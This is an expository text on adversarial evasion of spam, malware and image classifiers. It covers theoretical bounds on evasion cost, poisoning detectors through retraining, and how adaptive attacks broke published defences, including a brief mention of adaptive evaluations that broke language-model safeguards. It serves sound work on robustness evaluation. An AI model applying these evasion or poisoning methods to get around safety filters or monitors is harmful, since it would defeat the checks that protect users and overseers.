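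A defender can make any detector monotone by flagging an input whenever the original detector would flag some part of it. Any other monotone detector that catches everything the original catches will raise at least as many false alarms. For a linear filter with Boolean features, the most suspicious part of a message is the set of its words with positive weights, so the rule is equivalent to setting every negative weight to zero.

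Negative weights would make the toy spam filter from the first section easier to evade. The filter gives 3 points for each mention of a product and 2 for each pressing word, and blocks totals above 9. The spammer's message scores 14. Suppose the filter also subtracts 2 points for each medical term, and adding one costs the spammer 0.5. Three medical terms get the message through, so the MAC is 1.5. Without the negative weights, the spammer has to delete three pressing words, and the MAC rises to 3.

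But a pharmacist might write a message with two mentions of the product, two pressing words and one medical term. The original filter scores it 8 and passes it, while the monotone filter scores it 10 and blocks it. The provider can let it through by raising the limit to 10, but this lowers the MAC to 2. The monotone filter is still harder to evade than the original, but by a smaller margin.

Long messages are the most likely to be wrongly flagged, because suspicious words accumulate and ordinary ones never count in the sender's favour. A filter can't avoid this by using the proportion of suspicious words instead of their number, since an adversary can lower the proportion by adding ordinary words. A monotone detector also can't treat missing content as suspicious, so it can't use clues such as the absence of fonts, which PDFrate relied on.

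### How far the MAC can be raised

Under some conditions, no detector that misses even a small share of malicious inputs can make evasion expensive for the rest. Suppose malicious inputs have n Boolean features that vary independently, and let d(x) be the number of features that have to change to turn x into a malicious input that the detector misses. Changing one feature changes d by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits how far d can stray from its mean m:

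P(d ≥ m + t) ≤ exp(−2t²/n) and P(d ≤ m − t) ≤ exp(−2t²/n)

Suppose the detector misses 1% of malicious inputs. For these, d is 0, which is m below the mean. The second inequality with t = m gives 0.01 ≤ exp(−2m²/n), and therefore

m ≤ √(n·ln(100)/2).

For n = 10,000 this is 151.7, so the average malicious input is at most 152 changes from a missed one. Setting t = 151.7 in the first inequality shows that at most 1% of inputs exceed the average distance by more than 151.7 changes. At least 99% of malicious inputs are therefore within 303 changes of a missed one, which is about 3% of the features.

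More accurate detectors gain surprisingly little. If the detector misses a share μ, the same argument gives a limit of √(n/2)·(√ln(1/μ) + √ln(100)) changes for 99% of inputs:

| Number of features | 1% missed | 0.1% missed | One in a million missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 33 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 303 | 337 | 414 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,034 | 3,375 | 4,145 |

With 10,000 features, cutting the number of inputs a classifier misses by a factor of 10,000 raises the limit on the adversary's changes by only 37%. Using a hundred times as many features raises the limit tenfold, so the adversary has to change a smaller share of them.

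The limit is close to what a detector can achieve if each feature is equally likely to be present or absent. Suppose a detector misses only the 1% of inputs with the fewest features present, which are those with up to about 4,884 features. About 99% of inputs have at most 5,116, so nearly all inputs are within 233 changes of a missed one, and some need almost that many. The limit is much less useful for email. If a typical message contains 100 of 10,000 possible words, two such messages differ in at most 200 words, so a limit of 303 adds no information. The spam filters Lowd and Meek tested were far from any such limit, since the median evasion of their naive Bayes filter took 23 changes.

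Real features aren't independent either. Suppose they come in blocks of 100, and all the features in a block always have the same value. Changing a block can then change d by 100, and the limit for 10,000 features rises from 303 to 3,034. With stronger dependence, there may be no useful limit. If the 1% of malware that a detector misses belongs to one family that differs from all other malware in 5,000 features, any other malware needs at least 5,000 changes to evade detection.

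The argument also assumes that the adversary will accept any malicious input that the classifier misses. But the nearest missed message may advertise a different product, which doesn't help a spammer who sells watches. If the message must contain a link to a particular shop and the filter blocks every message with that link, the MAC is infinite, even if the filter misses 1% of all spam.

Small changes to an image can also destroy the content the adversary wants to preserve. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best model got wrong under attack. After three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify them, the researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study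 was small, but it suggests that some apparent evasions had changed the correct answer.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem only shows that a missed input exists nearby. When features are equally likely to be present or absent, a missed input that the adversary already knows will typically differ from the target in about 5,000 of 10,000 features. Finding one within 303 changes of the target may take more queries than the adversary can make.

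### Retraining on the adversary's queries

An adversary who queries the filter to find an evasion also gives the defender examples to retrain on. Retraining helps most if the disguise uses content that is rare in legitimate mail, because the filter can then learn to block that content with few false alarms. It also has to happen before the adversary has sent most of the spam. Li and Vorobeychik consider ordinary retraining a weak defence because adversaries adapt quickly and labelling new examples is expensive. The most important queries to retrain on are those that got past the filter, and someone must first recognise them as malicious. Li and Vorobeychik's own method avoids this delay by computing likely evasions in advance.

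An adversary who knows that the defender will retrain can choose queries to mislead the detector. Li and Vorobeychik mention one such attack, the "red herring", which Newsome and colleagues analysed in 2006. The adversary includes an irrelevant feature in the early examples, so that the detector learns to require it, and then omits that feature from the real attack.

An adversary can also use retraining to cause false alarms. The mechanism is the one that made Dalvi and colleagues' game go round in circles, in which words stop looking innocent once they appear in spam. Suppose a word occurs in 20% of legitimate mail and 1% of spam. A naive Bayes filter gives it a score of ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0. An adversary now sends spam that always contains the word, and the provider retrains the filter on it:

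| Adversary's share of all spam | Spam that contains the word | Word's new score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | −2.3 |
| 10% | 10.9% | −0.6 |
| 50% | 50.5% | +0.9 |

Suppose a competitor's newsletter contains three such words and scores 5 points below the threshold. If the adversary sends 1% of all spam, the newsletter's score rises by about 2 points and the filter still lets it through. If the adversary sends 10%, the score rises by about 7 points and the filter blocks the newsletter. The attack can work even if the filter blocks all of the adversary's own messages, because the filter learns from blocked messages too, though each blocked message may use up part of an account's allowance.

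The provider can test each retrained filter on set-aside legitimate mail and reject the update if false alarms increase. This protects the newsletter only if the test includes similar mail, because a filter can block one sender completely with hardly any effect on the overall false-alarm rate. If some of the adversary's messages evade the old filter, rejecting the update means they will continue to get through.

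## Testing a claim that a classifier resists adaptive adversaries

A defender who has hardened a classifier still has to find out whether it resists an adversary who knows how the defence works. Calling the classifier robust doesn't help, because no experiment could refute so vague a statement. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask anyone who proposes a defence to state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a detector, a testable claim of resistance has this form:

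An adversary with knowledge K and up to q queries can find a negative instance of cost C or less for no more than a share v of target instances, while the detector flags no more than a share a of harmless inputs.

The claim also has to name the cost function. An attack refutes the claim only if it keeps to these terms. If a provider claims that spammers can't evade its filter by changing up to ten words, a spammer who evades it by rewriting the whole message hasn't refuted the claim, but may have shown that the claim has little practical value.

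A claim that holds against an adversary with full knowledge also holds against every less informed adversary, but the reverse isn't true. An adversary with full knowledge and unlimited computing power succeeds on exactly those targets whose MAC is at most C, so the claim depends only on the MAC. With less knowledge, it also depends on how hard it is to search for an instance that evades detection.

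### What attacks and proofs establish

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the target's MAC and a certificate gives a lower bound, but a failed attack gives no bound at all. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this an asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, because an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that there is none.

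Random testing is a poor substitute for an attack because an adversary deliberately searches for the rare cases where a system fails. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

When testers use several attacks, they should count a malicious input as caught only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack evades a detector with 50 of 100 malicious inputs, and another evades it with 30 of the remaining 50 but none of the first 50. The detector catches 50% of the inputs against the first attack and 70% against the second, but only 20% against an adversary who tries both.

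### Attacks that failed for the wrong reasons

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted in 2018. The designers claimed that all nine resisted a fully informed attacker, but none had a certificate. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, which means that the slope of the score gave an attacker no useful direction. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set.

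One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the brightness to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the encoding's slope is zero almost everywhere and an ordinary gradient attack can't tell which way to change the image. On CIFAR-10, a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against an attack the designers had built for this encoding. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding to compute the scores but treated each step as a ramp when they computed the slope. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. Adding the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the network had trained against an attack that was too weak.

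The slope can also be random, as in another defence that resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, and accuracy fell to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the slope over fresh random draws and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the network ten times out of ten. In other defences, the slope vanished or exploded because the input passed through a very long chain of computations.

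Some of the original results already showed signs of faulty attacks. Against thermometer encoding, adversarial images that the designers had made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while their attack with full knowledge left it at 80%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the attack with full knowledge must have been faulty. Other signs are a single large step that works better than many small ones, a random search that finds evasions the gradient attack missed, and an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on changes. An unlimited attack should always succeed, since a spammer, for example, could replace the whole message with a harmless one.

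The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce their claimed accuracy.

### Why adaptive tests also misled

Defenders responded by testing against attacks designed for their own defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. Under attack, most of the defended classifiers were no more accurate than undefended ones. Designers of twelve of the thirteen defences replied and confirmed the results.

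Many of the original tests reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others used an attack with the wrong objective. One defence gave each class of image its own detector and rejected an image unless the detector for the predicted class accepted it. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors at once, though an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and tried to raise only that detector's score. This reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of unaltered images.

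A second defence rejected inputs whose scores changed too much under random noise and inputs that seemed too far from the decision boundary. The designers' attack combined four goals in one formula. Its steps were proportional to the formula's slope, which can be as small as 0.00001 when a network is confident, so the attack barely changed the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an altered image that the network misclassified with confidence, then used binary search along the line between that image and the original to find a point that passed both checks. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

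Tramèr and colleagues conclude that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Withstanding a fixed set of attacks, however strong, therefore doesn't prove that a defence is robust. AutoAttack, the set used for RobustBench's figures, had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied. On two of those four, it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely.

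Failed attacks are some evidence of robustness if the testers have tried hard and can explain why they stopped. For the defence with one detector per class, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and restarted the attack ten times, which lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence was also simple, and they saw no sign that its gradients were useless to an attacker. They consider a much better attack unlikely but stress that, without a certificate, their evidence is only empirical.

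Combining defences doesn't reliably help either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports successful attacks on three combinations of weak defences. The combinations were not much harder to beat than the individual defences in them.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty published defences that later work has shown to be ineffective. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because most defences are never re-examined. In 2019, only one paper re-examined earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Still, with so many known failures, the test results published with a new defence are weak evidence that it works until someone else has tried to break it.

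### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The pattern persists, though with more exceptions. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that robustness even to small changes remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigour. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that adversarial training and certified defences are the approaches that have survived adaptive tests, but that adversarial training protects only against the kind of change used in training, and certificates usually cover changes too small for the eye to detect.

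Like earlier defences, one called AAA proved weaker against an adaptive attack. It leaves a classifier's labels alone but distorts the scores, so that a step towards the boundary often looks like a step away from it. Its designers had already revised it once after reviewers found a way around it. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, attacked the revised version with a search that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, and accuracy under attack on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. They then proposed a distortion with abrupt jumps, which does better in their own tests.

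*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) follows better practice by testing another score-distorting defence with two adaptive attacks and taking the more successful one as the main result. The defence beats AAA under this standard. But both attacks come from earlier papers, and reused attacks misled many of the designers in 2020.

Adversarial patches are conspicuous patterns that mislead software for locating objects in images. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defence, SAC, while another, PAD, held up. It attributes PAD's success partly to a complex component that makes gradient-based optimisation difficult. Several defences that obstructed gradients were broken in 2018, so this explanation is a reason to try an attack that doesn't use gradients before trusting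 the result.

For safeguards on language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive evaluation broke twelve well-known defences, either fully or substantially.

Some of this testing may become automatic. Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents can do it from a defence's paper and code. In the March 2025 version, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. The final version reports 37% for the strongest group of agents combined, and 87% for simplified defences written as exercises. Newer models may well do better. A defender could use such agents as an easy first test, but their failure to break a defence proves no more than any other failed attack.

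### A report on an invented filter

Suppose an email provider claims that a spammer who knows its filter's features and training method, but not its weights, can get at most 5% of blocked spam through by changing up to ten words per message. The spammer sees only labels and may make 10,000 queries per message. Each changed word costs 1. The provider tests 1,000 spam messages that the filter blocks, along with 10,000 legitimate ones:

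| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Median cost of the best evasion found, with full knowledge | 12 |
| Certified lower bound on the MAC | 4 for 700 messages, none for 300 |
| Legitimate messages blocked | 50 of 10,000 (0.5%) |
| Evaded within ten words, with full knowledge | 42% |
| Evaded within ten words, labels only, 100 queries | 1% |
| Evaded within ten words, labels only, 1,000 queries | 9% |
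| Evaded within ten words, labels only, 10,000 queries | 31% |

The median of 12 is an upper bound on the median MAC, because a better attack could lower the figure. The median also doesn't show how few changes the easiest messages need, and a spammer who has several equally good versions of a sales pitch will start with the one that needs the fewest.

The certificates prove that 700 of the messages can't get through with three changes or fewer. Since that is more than half, the median MAC is at least 4, which puts it between 4 and 12. The gap may be due to a weak attack or a weak verifier, and the provider can't tell which from these figures. For the other 300 messages, the MAC could be as low as 1. The certificates also apply only to the messages tested. If those were a random sample, the provider could expect to certify roughly 67% to 73% of similar spam, but that estimate may not hold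 if spammers change what they send.

Readers need the false-alarm rate to interpret all the other results, because blocking more mail can raise the MAC. At a million legitimate messages a day, a rate of 0.5% means 5,000 blocked by mistake, and the 5% used in the test of the per-class detectors would mean 50,000. The provider should compare two filters only at the same false-alarm rate, or plot how the results change as the threshold moves.

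The last row refutes the provider's claim, since 31% is far above 5%. The test doesn't refute a weaker claim limited to 100 queries, but a more efficient search might. The success rate was still rising at 10,000 queries, with no sign in the table of levelling off. At least 42% of the messages have an evasion within ten words, so more queries could raise the rate to at least that level. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues note that attacks without access to a model's internals often need more than 100,000 queries.

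### Secrecy and delay

The MAC depends on the classifier and the cost function, not on what the adversary knows, so hiding the filter's weights can't raise it, though it can make evasions harder to find. In the example, secrecy alone accounts for the difference between 31% and 42%, and a leak would remove that difference.

For this reason, Athalye and colleagues want defenses tested against an adversary who knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and queries reveal nothing about it, as with a cryptographic key. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can qualify, but a fixed random vector added to a network's scores doesn't, because an adversary who knows the expected scores can subtract them to recover the vector. A filter's weights satisfy both conditions poorly, since replacing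 them means retraining the filter and every answer to a query reveals something about them.

A defence that distorts only the scores leaves the decision boundary where it was, so it has no effect on an adversary who uses only labels, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge about their own defence. At most, it can make evasion as hard for an adversary who uses scores as it already is for one who uses only labels.

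A defence that only delays an attacker may still be useful. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats it as an open question whether defences that fall to a fully informed attacker might still be effective against one who can only send queries. Athalye and colleagues object that a defence doesn't become more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. That is true of an attack run on the adversary's own computer, but delay can matter when every query is an email. At 2,000 emails a day, 10,000 queries take five days. A defence that triples the number of queries makes it fifteen days, which is too late for spam advertising a sale that ends in a week. More queries also give a provider that monitors them more chances to notice the search.

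Retraining the filter every week could also interrupt a fifteen-day search, but only if the new filter blocks the messages that the spammer has learned will get past the old one. A provider that relies on delay therefore has to test the whole system, including the account limits and retraining schedule, and publish the result separately from the result for a spammer with full knowledge. For a filter that runs on the spammer's own computer, only the full-knowledge result is relevant.
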